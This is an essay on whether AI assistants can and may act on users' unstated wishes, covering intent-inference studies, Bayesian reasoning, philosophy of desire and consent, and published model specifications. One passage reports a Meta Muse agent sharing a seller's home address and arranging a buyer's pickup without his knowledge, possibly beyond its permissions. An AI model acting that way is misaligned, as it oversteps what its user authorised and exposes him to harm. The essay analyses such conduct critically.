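# Whether AI could act on unspoken thoughts, and what that would mean for autonomy and consent

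## What it means for a machine to infer intent

To infer intent is to estimate what a person wants done from signals that do not fully state it. People do this for one another all day, and software has long done a crude version, such as when a search engine completes a half-typed query. The stakes rose once language models could operate browsers, calendars and payment cards, because they can now act on their guesses. Researchers in human-computer interaction, recommendation, robotics and neuroscience all work on the problem, but they use different signals and often have different ideas of what they are inferring.

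When a user types "book the usual" to the assistant on her phone, the assistant has to supply the restaurant, the time, the number of guests and the card for the deposit, each of which has several plausible options. Her request is underspecified, meaning that it fits several different actions given what the system knows. The same three words may fit only one table for a waiter who knows her habits after serving her every Friday for a year.

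Laguilles (2026), in *Zest launches AI restaurant concierge for group chats*, describes an assistant of roughly this sort, which works by text message and can draw on up to two years of a user's dining history. An assistant with no such record could ask the user, but in a planning experiment in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), language models that had to work out a person's unstated goals tended not to ask questions unprompted. Alternatively, an assistant can offer several interpretations at once. The prompt in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) has a model list up to five interpretations of an unclear question, with an answer to each. This suits questions, where an extra answer takes only a few seconds to read, but not restaurant bookings, where the user wants only one table.

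### Signals, from instructions to brain recordings

A full instruction to book a table includes the restaurant, time, party size and card. A fragment such as "the usual" is also meant as a message, but the sender leaves the receiver to fill in some of the content.

In *SpeechLess*, Kim, Jadeja and colleagues (2026) measured how well an assistant infers intent when users leave words out. They built an augmented-reality assistant that stores a user's earlier questions with the place, time and object they concerned. Eighteen people then queried it in a laboratory with complete sentences ("When does the next M11 bus arrive?"), with keywords ("bus?") or with no words at all. The assistant answered complete sentences correctly 95.4% of the time. It inferred the right intent from keywords 86.7% of the time, and from silence 83.3%.

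The figure for silent mode looks better than it should. Kim and colleagues left silence out of the harder task of comparing two objects because it gives no clue about what to compare. The system also failed in silent mode when more than one stored memory fitted the place. The team had planted 45 memories for each of three invented users instead of using the participants' own, so the test was whether the system could recover a known question, which is easier than discovering a wish. Participants split almost evenly over which mode they liked best. One who found silence the hardest complained, "I can't control it to reason in a certain way".

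Past behaviour and context are evidence of what a person wants, even though the person does not mean them as a message. Someone who ate at the same trattoria on nine Fridays went there for dinner, not to inform a booking system. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a personal agent that acts on details a user mentioned only once and can turn a recipe video she saved on Instagram into a grocery list. She chose to save the video, but the agent inferred that she wanted to shop for the ingredients. *IntPro* (2026) describes a go-between model that infers intent either from the present situation alone or after retrieving records of what the same user wanted in earlier situations.

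A wearer may or may not mean a look as communication, and *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that treat gaze differently. GazePointAR combines gaze with pointing and conversation to work out what a word like "that" refers to, so the look is part of what the wearer is communicating. EyeGesener responds to intentional eye gestures and filters out everyday eye movement to avoid activating the glasses by accident. AiGet uses gaze, surroundings and a user profile to offer information the wearer has not requested, so someone who only meant to look at a poster may receive a suggestion.

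Muscle signals raise the same difficulty. Electromyography, which records muscles' electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, can detect a small pinch of the fingers that the wearer has learned to use as a click. The electrodes record a twitch or a nervous clench just as accurately, although the wearer intends only the pinch as a message.

Brain recordings are the least deliberate source overall, but attempted speech is a large exception. A brain-computer interface (BCI) uses a trained model, called a decoder, to turn recorded brain activity into commands or words. When a paralysed user tries to speak, even if no intelligible sound results, the brain activity is as much a message as typing is. Words that a person says only inwardly, some of which implants can now decode, may be meant for the device or for nobody. The brain activity that goes with wanting, weighing options or daydreaming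 isn't meant for the device or anyone else.

### Wanting, deciding and permitting

People can have many desires at once, some in conflict, without having decided to pursue any of them. On Friday afternoon the user may want to eat at the trattoria, save money and stay on the sofa.

An intention is a commitment to do something, and it settles the question of what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), citing the philosopher Michael Bratman on this commitment, describes intention as "not merely predominant desire". Once the user intends to go to the trattoria, she stops weighing it against staying on the sofa and starts looking for a babysitter.

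Not every philosopher accepts that commitment is a separate mental state. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* reports general agreement only that intentions are closely linked to desires and beliefs. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) argues that an intention is just a desire paired with a belief. If so, a machine that measured the relevant desires and beliefs well enough would have identified the intention, whereas on Bratman's view it could measure them perfectly and still miss the decision. The dispute matters less for a booking system than one might expect, since both sides can accept that people want many things they never set out to get.

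Inner speech is talking silently to oneself without trying to move the mouth. *Inner Speech* (Fernyhough, 2026) describes it as often more compressed than speech aloud, and as ranging from forms that keep tone and accent to abstract forms with almost no sound. Some people probably have no inner speech, though current methods may be unable to identify them.

A person acts autonomously when her actions follow from her own values and reasons rather than from pressure, deception or an impulse she would disown. Many accounts tie autonomy to the preferences she would endorse after reflection. An assistant that orders wine for someone who is trying to stop drinking may satisfy her desire while working against her autonomy.

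Consent is permission that one person gives another, and it changes what the other may do. For example, a person's consent makes charging her card for a deposit a service rather than a misuse. Consent normally requires that she understand what she is permitting and be free to refuse. Philosophers disagree about whether she must also communicate it.

### Three senses of mind reading

People use "mind reading" for three different achievements, and each needs its own kind of proof.

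Predicting a choice means saying in advance which of several options a person will take. A system can predict a choice of restaurant from a dining record, and might predict a choice between two buttons from a brain recording. The prediction is easy to check against what the person then chooses. But a correct prediction does not show that she had already decided when the system made it, let alone that she endorses the choice. A smoker's next cigarette is very predictable, even if she wants to quit.

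Decoding inner speech means recovering all or part of a sentence that a person says silently. Experimenters can check the output against the words they asked the volunteer to say. Fernyhough notes some success in classifying simple inner utterances from electroencephalography, the recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Even if the technique worked perfectly, it would produce only a transcript, such as "book the usual", and the machine would still have to infer what the person meant. If inner speech is often compressed, the decoder might return even less, perhaps "usual" or the first half of a restaurant's name. People also silently say things they neither want nor intend, such as song lyrics or replies they are glad they never gave.

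Detecting a wish that the person has not put into words is the most ambitious of the three. The system has no sentence to transcribe, and there may be no choice to wait for. Yuan and colleagues say that a pair of glasses would have to distinguish between an explicit command, a passing observation, mere curiosity, and a situation in which help would be unwelcome. An unspoken wish is also harder to confirm. The obvious check is to make the suggestion and see whether the person accepts it, but the suggestion itself may have partly produced her "yes".

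### How a guess combines the person with everybody else

Whatever the signal, one rule governs the inference. It is Bayes' rule, and in words it says that the probability of an intent, given a signal, is proportional to the prior probability of that intent multiplied by the probability of seeing the signal if the person has that intent:

P(intent | signal) ∝ P(intent) × P(signal | intent)

The prior is what the system assumes about a person's wish before it sees their signal. *Where and What* (2026) applies the rule to recommendation. Its method starts with a prior over items and treats the conversation as a result of the user's preferences. It then infers those preferences from the conversation, using a language model to compare the hypothesis that the user likes an item with the hypothesis that the user dislikes it.

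A weak signal may not outweigh the prior, which is how common each intention is among users. Suppose 70% of users want A and 30% want B. The system detects a weak signal, such as a glance that lingers on B, which occurs in 55% of the people who want B and 45% of those who want A. Among 1,000 users, 165 of the 300 who want B show the signal, as do 315 of the 700 who want A. Only 34% of the 480 people who show the signal want B, so the system does A even though the signal pointed to B.

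A user whose glance did not linger is even more likely to want A, so the system does A for everyone. It is right for the 70% of users who want A, wrong for everyone who wants B, and no more accurate than a system with no sensor. Trusting the glance and ignoring the prior would be worse, since that policy would be right only 55% of the time.

Now suppose the signal occurs in 95% of those who want B and 5% of those who want A. It appears in 285 of the 300 people who want B and 35 of the 700 who want A, so the probability of B rises to 89% and the system does B. When a signal is equally reliable in both directions, as in these two cases, it has to be more than 70% reliable to overturn a 70% majority. Below that point, the output mostly reflects what people in general want, even if the sensor seems to be reading the individual. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the score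 the same system would get with no sensor data.

Knowing a user's history usually improves the system's guess. If she chose B on nine of her last ten visits, the system can start from a prior of 90% for B instead of the population's 30%. Even if the weak signal then points towards A, the probability of B only falls to 88%, so the system still picks B. That is what she asked for if she typed "the usual". But if she typed nothing, the system is relying on her past choices, and it will be wrong on the one night she wants something different.

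The rule produces only probabilities, so the machine also needs a way to decide what to do with them. A 34% chance that the user wants the other restaurant is a decent reason to ask her, particularly if the deposit is not refundable.

### Capability and permission

In September 2026, an early user of Muse had given the agent a Facebook Marketplace listing to handle. According to Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, shared the seller's address and arranged a pickup, all without him realising that anyone was coming. It was reasonable to infer that he wanted this, since he was trying to sell something, but that does not show he had permitted it. Sood reported that it remained unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had, and that Meta was investigating.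 Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, wrote that the case raised the question of how much access such agents should have at all.

In its launch announcement, Meta promises that Muse checks with people before sensitive actions, but its examples, emails and purchases, don't cover a home address. The seller may have given standing consent, permission in advance for a class of future acts, without realizing everything it covered. A designer could appeal instead to hypothetical consent, the consent the seller would have given if asked. But the system would have to infer that too, and with a weak signal its answer would again be what most people would have agreed to.

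Permission gets less attention than accuracy. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (Zargham, Ferguson et al., 2026) notes that evaluations of proactive systems, which act without explicit instructions, often overlook users' sense of control and consent over actions they did not request. *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority expects providers to give customers meaningful control over how much an assistant may do on its own.

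We need evidence on two questions about any such system. The first is whether it can infer a person's intent, which requires a signal that reveals enough about her at that moment to change a guess based on what she, or people like her, usually want. The second is whether she would permit that inference.

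## What a person types, means and wants

Anyone testing whether a system has inferred what a person wants must first decide what counts as the right answer. What the person types has a literal meaning and a meaning she intends to convey. She may also leave unstated a craving, a plan and a view of how she would like to live. A system can get one of these right and the others wrong.

Suppose an office worker told her AI assistant in January that she was trying to quit smoking. Later, half an hour before giving a presentation, she types, "Is there anywhere near here that sells cigarettes?"

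### Six targets for one request

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue, disagree about which of these things a system should aim at. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, by the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), lists six candidates. An AI agent could follow a person's instructions, or her expressed intentions, meaning what she intends it to do. It could follow her revealed preferences, which it infers from her behaviour, or her informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she were rational and informed. It could serve her interests, meaning what is objectively best for her. Or it could follow values and do what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that.

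A slightly different division of the list is useful for a personal assistant, because what a user wants right now can differ from the goal it serves.

| Layer | In the smoker's case | What an assistant that followed only this layer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Literal instruction | A yes-or-no question about shops | Answer "yes" |
| Intended meaning | A request for a shop that is open now | Give a name and directions |
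| Immediate desire | To smoke within a few minutes | Order a pack to the front desk, if that is quicker |
| Final goal | To be calm at three o'clock | Offer to run through the slides with her |
| Endorsed preference | To get through the day without smoking | Remind her of her plan and suggest nicotine gum |
| Interest | Her long-term health | Withhold the address |

Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that AI should not follow instructions very literally. Gabriel's example is an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives another example, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

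Following the intended meaning avoids that kind of mistake, but Gabriel points out that intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful. An agent may also have to act when its user has not formed any intention about the matter.

The last two rows of the table lead to the same answer for this smoker, since she would rather quit and quitting would be good for her. They lead to different answers for a colleague who has read the same health warnings, thought hard about them and decided that she would rather smoke. An assistant that gives the colleague the address follows her endorsed preference but puts her health at risk. Gabriel includes autonomy in his list of widely accepted components of well-being, along with health and social relationships, so an assistant that hides the shop from her protects one of her interests at the expense of another.

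An assistant that considers values must also consider other people. If the smoker planned to light up in a car she shares with an asthmatic colleague, an assistant that considered only her preferences and interests could miss the main objection, that the smoke could harm her colleague. Gabriel favours principles that let users direct the assistant to some extent, within objective limits. This is sensible, but the assistant must still work out how much each layer should count when the smoker types her question.

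### What the speaker meant to convey

The step from the literal question to the intended meaning has the clearest theory behind it. In "Meaning" (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two kinds of meaning. Spots on a child's skin mean measles without anyone intending anything. When a speaker means something, she intends to produce a response in her hearer, such as a belief or an action, and she intends him to respond partly because he recognises that intention.

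In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), Grice explained how speakers convey more than their words state. Hearers assume that a speaker is cooperating, which involves giving enough information, telling the truth, staying relevant and being clear. If her words would fail one of these standards when taken literally, hearers look for something she could have meant that would meet it. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature. Linguists usually class a question that works as a request as an indirect speech act, but the hearer's reasoning is much the same:

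1. The smoker has asked whether any shop nearby sells cigarettes.
2. A bare "yes" would be useless to her, and she has no apparent reason to ask an idle question.
3. She can expect the assistant to realise this.
4. So she is asking for a shop that she can reach now.

A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. If the smoker adds, "I'm not buying any, I'm checking the rules on shops near schools," she was not asking for directions after all.

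Suppose the assistant notices that her message contains four typing errors and that she has bought cigarettes before each of her last three presentations. It might correctly conclude that she is frightened and would love someone to postpone the meeting. In Grice's terms, the errors mean fear in the way that spots mean measles. She did not intend the assistant to recognise her fear, so she has not told it anything about the meeting.

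If the assistant sends directions to a kiosk, it can therefore truthfully tell her afterwards that she asked for them, whereas if it postpones the meeting, it can only tell her that it guessed. Something else, such as permission she gave earlier, might justify acting on the guess. Grice's account does not, because a wish that a speaker never meant to convey is no part of what she meant, however accurately a machine detects it.

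Hearers often disagree even about what a speaker meant. For *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote ten prompts that implied a wish for information, ten that implied a wish for guidance (such as "I don't know how to start this assignment") and ten that mainly expressed a feeling. In their first experiment, 51 people read short definitions of the three kinds and sorted the prompts. On average, two people gave a prompt the same label 61% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.41, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. On the most divisive prompt, the most popular label got only 43% of the votes.

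Five language models then sorted the same prompts. GPT-4o matched the most popular human label on 26 of the 30, GPT-4 on 22, and GPT-3.5 on 10, the number expected from guessing among three labels. These models are now several generations old, so their ranking is little help in judging a current assistant. The disagreement among the human readers should stay relevant for longer. It also limits what a high score can mean, because the models were scored against the majority view of other readers, not against an account from someone who had typed the prompt and knew what she meant.

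In the second experiment, 84 people each rated 20 answers for relevance and quality on five-point scales. Each prompt had two answers, one from a model given a brief definition of that kind of prompt and one from a model without it. The definition raised ratings overall. Quality ratings rose by 0.40 points on prompts that implied a wish for guidance and by 0.33 on expressive ones, but Hota and Jokinen found no reliable improvement on prompts that implied a wish for information.

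In the third experiment, 29 participants compared the two versions side by side and preferred the answer written with the definition in 196 of 290 choices, or 68%. The preference would probably be weaker on ordinary prompts, because Hota and Jokinen drew the ten pairs from cases where ratings of the two answers had differed by more than two points. Both later experiments show that answers improve when somebody tells the model what kind of thing the user is implying, but neither tested whether a model can work that out unaided.

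### Wanting a cigarette and wanting not to want it

Even if the assistant had a sensor that detected the smoker's craving without error, the sensor would not necessarily reveal what she wants.

Michael Bratman described intention as a commitment in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). A smoker can want a cigarette at a quarter to three and also want to reach bedtime without smoking, but she cannot rationally intend both, because she knows she cannot do both. Her craving may be just as strong after she decides to abstain as it was before, in which case a sensor that detects the craving cannot show whether she has made that decision.

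Harry Frankfurt gave another reason in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. Frankfurt paid particular attention to what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants one of her desires to be the one that moves her to act.

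Frankfurt compared several kinds of addict. An unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to refrain, and she wants the second desire to win. A willing addict is glad of the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for someone who has no preference about which of her desires prevails. Three smokers of these kinds could produce identical readings on the craving sensor. An assistant that ordered cigarettes for all of them would help the willing smoker, but it would also help the unwilling smoker act on a desire she wants to resist. The wanton would get her cigarette, but the assistant would be neither respecting nor ignoring her preference about the craving, because she has none.

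A sensor that also detected second-order desires would help, but it is not obvious that the higher desire is always the one to obey. In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are only more desires, and that being about other desires does not explain why they should represent what the person wants. A person could also have third-order desires about them, and so on. Frankfurt held that the series ends when a person identifies decisively with one of her desires, but Watson thought it arbitrary to stop there.

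The objection matters in practice. Someone who grew up being told that rest is laziness may wish she didn't want a day off. If she thought about where that attitude came from, she might reject it and still want the day off. So a second-order desire is evidence of an endorsed preference, but it doesn't prove one.

In much of everyday life, detecting a desire does reveal what someone wants. A person who wants to know when the next bus comes has no view about whether she ought to want that, and she isn't struggling against the desire. But when her desires conflict, when she hasn't yet decided, or when she would rather be free of a desire, detecting it doesn't reveal what she wants, and a more accurate craving sensor would not help.

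### Preferences inferred from behaviour

Most systems can't sense cravings, but they do have records of what people did, and there are good reasons to use them. Gabriel notes that the data are accessible, that economists have thoroughly studied how to infer preferences from behaviour, and that this method could let an agent respond in real time without waiting for instructions. Behaviour also corrects some of what people report about themselves. If a user says she loves opera but has turned down every ticket for six years, her refusals can help her assistant decide what to book.

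The first difficulty is that any behaviour fits many preferences. Gabriel calls this problem degeneracy, a term he takes from the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. A woman who buys a pack of cigarettes every Friday may enjoy smoking, be failing to quit, or be buying for her brother. In the extreme case, a person indifferent between all outcomes could do anything without acting against her preferences.

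To choose between these explanations, a system needs assumptions about how reliably people act on their own judgement. In Bayes' rule, those assumptions determine the probability of the signal given the intent. Suppose that half of all smokers would, on reflection, rather quit, and that the system sees one smoker buy a pack. If it assumes that people mostly buy what they endorse, it might expect a purchase from 90% of contented smokers and only 10% of those who would rather quit. After the purchase, the chance that this smoker would rather quit is then 10%. If it assumes instead that addiction drives many purchases, it might expect a purchase from 80% of those who would rather quit, and the chance rises to 47%. Seeing more purchases would not settle which assumption is right.

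Habit, temptation and error can each lead a person to do things she would not stand by. Habit is the simplest case. A smoker who quit last week may stop at the kiosk on her way to work because she has done so for ten years, and be surprised to find herself in the queue.

Temptation can reverse a preference within hours. Gabriel lists severe hyperbolic discounting among the reasons people choose things that harm them. In the usual formula, a reward of size A that is D hours away has a present value of

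V = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. Let the three o'clock cigarette be worth 4 to her, let going to bed at nine without having smoked be worth 10, and set k at 1 per hour. At nine in the morning the cigarette is worth 4/7, or 0.57, and the smoke-free day is worth 10/13, or 0.77, so she prefers to abstain. At three in the afternoon the cigarette is worth 4 and the smoke-free day only 10/7, or 1.43, so she smokes. The sizes of the two rewards never changed. A purchase record contains only the afternoon's preference.

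A defender of revealed preferences can answer that the system should watch more of her behaviour. She left her lighter at home in the morning and threw half a pack in the bin last night, and these choices are good evidence that she is trying to stop. But the record now contains conflicting choices, and the system needs a reason to treat the morning's as more truly hers. Most people would agree that they are, but that is a judgement about her and not something the system observed.

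Mistaken beliefs are easier to correct. Someone who buys cigarettes labelled "light" because she believes they are safer would probably choose differently if she knew they are not. Gabriel's informed preferences cover this case because they are what she would want if she had the facts and reasoned well. But a system that uses them no longer reports what it observed, because it has applied its own judgment. Information also doesn't help the smoker who is about to give a presentation, because she already knows the risks.

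Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people who come to accept deprivation because they have had little hope of anything better. A smoker who has failed to quit six times may stop wanting to, and a system that learned from her behaviour would classify her as content. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive.

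Some researchers would therefore look at what underlies preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence of those things but are not what AI should be aligned with. But "values" can be too vague to act on, a complaint that *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) makes about Gabriel's definition. It proposes treating values as the criteria a person uses to choose, excluding those that are merely a means to something else. Researchers can then ask people about their values directly. If the smoker said that a good break gets her away from her desk with someone she likes, the assistant would learn something that years of purchase records might never show.

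### Wishes that form in the asking

All of this assumes that the smoker has a wish for the system to find. Some wishes may not take definite form until the person says something or makes a choice. If a friend asks why she wants to go outside, she might think for a moment and answer, "I suppose I just want ten minutes away from my desk." She may be reporting a wish she already had, or she may have felt only a vague restlessness that became this wish when she put it into words. The philosopher Charles Taylor argued that people partly shape some of their feelings by finding words for them.

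Psychologists have some evidence that choosing works similarly. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings. One bet had a high chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had held a definite preference beforehand, choosing and pricing should have revealed the same one. The mismatch is what one would expect if people work out their answer when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind, though they could also have had a preference already and made mistakes when setting prices.

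If so, a machine that infers a wish the person has not yet formed is neither right nor wrong, because there is no wish for its output to match. This problem is worse than inaccuracy, since a better sensor or a longer history would not fix it.

The best reply is that this is true of only some wishes. Many unspoken wishes are definite. The diner who types "book the usual" has a particular trattoria in mind, and someone with a shellfish allergy does not want the prawns, even if she hasn't thought about them. Even a half-formed wish has limits. The smoker may not have settled on what kind of break she wants, but she does not want to spend it on the phone to her landlord. If people construct preferences from values and reasons they already have, a system with information about those values and reasons can rule out many options in advance.

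A defender can also treat an unspoken wish as a disposition, a fact about what the person would answer if asked. Sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in water, and she might likewise prefer the window table before anyone mentions tables. But her answer may depend on how the question is put. This suggests that if she would give the same answer however someone fairly put the question, there is a fact for the system to get right. If her answer would instead change with the order of the options, there is no such fact, and a system that picks for her has made the choice itself.

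By this test, the objection applies mostly to unfamiliar and important choices, and not to routine wishes. Someone might be deciding, for example, whether to take a job abroad or what to write to an estranged brother. People often discover what they think about such things by talking them through. A machine that knew someone's wish before she did would also be most impressive in these cases.

Bratman held that intentions are typically partial and that people fill in the details later. Gabriel infers that a fast-moving AI system could face choices on which the user's explicit intentions give only incomplete guidance. If a user intends to have dinner out on Friday but has not thought about where, an assistant that books a table is completing her plan. It may choose well or badly, but it is not reading her mind, because she had no restaurant in mind.

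### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Companies that deploy assistants must decide how their models should treat unstated wishes before philosophers settle these questions. Two of them have published instructions on this.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's instructions for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to attend to five things. The first is a user's immediate desires, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new arguments. The second is the user's final goals, the motives behind the request. The third is background desiderata, standards a response should meet that the user might not mention even if asked about her goals, such as keeping to the programming language she is already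 using. The last two are her autonomy, meaning her right to decide matters within her own life, and her well-being, which includes her long-term flourishing.

Background desiderata are a reason for Claude to infer what users want, because users may not mention them even when asked. But Askell and Carlsmith also say that Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

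Askell and Carlsmith illustrate the deeper layers with a coding example. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. The inferred goal justifies telling the user about the other bugs, but the request determines what Claude changes. If Claude treated the smoker the same way, it would give her the address and perhaps briefly mention that she had been trying to quit. It would not lecture her, since Askell and Carlsmith count unrequested moralising as a failure.

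OpenAI's Model Spec sets rules for which instructions can override which. Some of its defaults are guidelines, which a model may depart from on implicit cues such as context or a user's history. In the October 2025 version, for example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Other defaults, including truthfulness and objectivity, change only if someone explicitly asks. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these are meant to anchor trust and should not "quietly drift based on vibes".

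Suppose the smoker's messages make it obvious that she hopes to hear that one cigarette cannot hurt. Under this division, the model may respond to that hope by answering gently, but it must not change the facts to suit her. Askell and Carlsmith reach the same result for a different reason, since they ask Claude not to tell even white lies.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published on October 29, 2026, addresses unstated wishes much more directly than the last. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the new one keeps the division between implicit and explicit overrides. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around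 Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users may ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer the request from what it thinks they want to hear.

A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers memories and earlier conversations. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the model should keep what a user said apart from what it has concluded about her, and should not treat a single request as a lasting preference. If she buys cigarettes once in March, for example, the model should not start adding them to her weekly shopping. Preferences it infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level of authority.

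The new version also addresses endorsed preferences. A passage Mowshowitz quotes warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model should still consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and it can mention that she might regret an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. That would rule out withholding the kiosk's address because the model predicts she would thank it tomorrow.

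The two companies therefore handle the ordinary request similarly, giving the address and at most a reminder. The companies differ more in method. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they give little guidance on hard cases. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents describe.

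Suppose the smoker had typed in January, "Don't help me buy cigarettes, even if I ask." Under the 2025 Model Spec, a later message supersedes a contradictory earlier one at the same level of authority, which favours this afternoon's request. But the Model Spec also tells the model to respect the intent behind instructions, and she wrote January's instruction to bind herself on an afternoon like this one. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to balance her autonomy against her well-being, but she exercised her autonomy on both occasions. The assistant does not need to infer either wish, because she has stated both, but it still has to decide which one to act on.

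## Tests of systems that guess intent from text and behaviour

The smoker's assistant had a typed question to interpret. A proactive assistant may have no request, so it has to judge whether the user wants help at that moment as well as what help she wants. Researchers have built such assistants for desktops, phones and smart glasses. They usually test an assistant by scoring its guesses against a list of right answers, and sometimes by having people use it for about a week.

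### From observation to action

Most designs repeat a loop in which the assistant observes something, updates its record of the user, estimates whether she needs help, and then acts, asks or stays silent.

*PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows conversations through glasses, a computer or a phone. Suppose an engineer is using it in a meeting when a colleague mentions "churn", a term she doesn't know. A language model called IntentFlow receives each new fragment of transcribed speech and chooses one of three responses. It can stay silent until the next fragment arrives. It can intervene fast, using only the recent conversation, for example to explain "churn". Or it can offer full assistance, searching its memory of the user before composing a reply. After that search it may still say nothing.

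The memory has three layers. A short profile holds stable facts, such as the engineer's field, and the model receives it at every step. A working memory holds the current session, and a long-term store holds earlier ones. When a session ends, the system revises the profile. It gradually lowers its confidence in old preferences, strengthens those that the new session supports and overwrites faded ones that the session contradicts. It also discards unusual preferences with little support, so one late-night pizza order should not be recorded as a lasting preference.

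*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built for smart glasses, whose batteries cannot power a camera all day. Location, motion and sound sensors run continuously because they use little power. The camera takes a picture once a minute, or every five seconds if the wearer is moving or near somewhere like a shop or a station. A model that handles images and text describes the scene and decides whether the wearer needs help. If so, it picks from 20 tools, such as a bus timetable or a price lookup.

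Before a message appears, ProAgent runs two more checks. It compares successive images to see whether the wearer is still looking at the same thing, since someone who walks past a pair of headphones probably doesn't want to know what they cost elsewhere. It also blocks messages that closely resemble a recent one. When Yang and colleagues removed these checks, the number of reminders nearly doubled, which a wearer would surely have noticed, but F1, a standard score that combines missed needs and unwanted offers, hardly changed.

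ProAgent also learns from spoken complaints. If the wearer says she doesn't care about the school bus at a particular stop, it stores that preference with the location and doesn't mention the bus the next time she passes.

### When to act, ask or stay silent

The last step of the loop turns a probability into a decision, and the standard rule for doing this dates from 1999. Horvitz derived it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* for LookOut, a Microsoft research program that analysed each email as the user opened it. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and could then open the user's calendar and fill in an appointment.

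Let B be the gain from a wanted act, meaning how much better off the user is than if the system had done nothing. Let C be the loss from an unwanted act, again compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability that she wants the act, the expected gain from acting is

pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive, and the system should act, when

p > C / (C + B)

Horvitz writes the rule with four values, one for each combination of whether the system acts and whether the user wants it to. Subtracting them in pairs gives this shorter form.

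Suppose an assistant is considering a tentative calendar hold for dinner on Friday. A correct hold saves the user a little effort, and a wrong one takes about as much effort to delete, so B = 1 and C = 1, and the threshold is 50%. Now suppose it is considering paying the restaurant's deposit. A correct payment saves the same small effort, but a wrong one could leave her overdrawn or arguing for a refund, so let C = 19. The threshold rises to 95%. At that threshold the assistant only breaks even, because among 100 payments the 95 correct ones gain 95 units and the five wrong ones lose 95.

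Horvitz also includes the option of asking. If a question reduces the user's gain by a small fixed amount k and she answers it correctly, asking has an expected gain of pB − k. Asking is better than staying silent when p is above k/B, and acting without asking is better than asking only when p is above 1 − k/C. With k = 0.1, the results for the two cases are as follows.

| Act | B | C | Threshold if it cannot ask | Best choice if it can ask |
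|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar hold | 1 | 1 | 50% | Silence below 10%, ask from 10% to 90%, act above 90% |
| Payment | 1 | 19 | 95% | Silence below 10%, ask from 10% to 99.5%, act above 99.5% |

An assistant that can ask without much bother to the user should therefore almost never pay without asking. But if answering a question would burden the user by half a unit or more, perhaps because she is driving in heavy traffic, asking about the calendar hold is never the best choice.

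The other values also change with circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted act does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. A rushed user may lose more when the system fails to help, which lowers it. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the thresholds for asking and acting directly.

The rule depends on the system's probabilities being accurate. An assistant that reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time loses an average of three units per payment. Someone also has to choose B and C, and a company that earns a commission on bookings has a reason to underestimate the cost of an unwanted booking. The rule also leaves out permission, which a user may not have given even for an act she wants.

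### Where the right answers came from

To score a guess about what someone wanted, researchers need a right answer to compare it with. They have obtained these answers in different ways, which affects what their scores can show about unexpressed wishes.

Xie and colleagues used 100 recorded sessions from work, study and daily life, divided into 3,936 turns. The people who supplied the sessions, or others who knew the subject, added to and deleted from a list of the needs that arose. About 42% of turns contained a need. At each turn a model either offered help or indicated that there was no need, and GPT-5.2 judged whether an offer matched the list.

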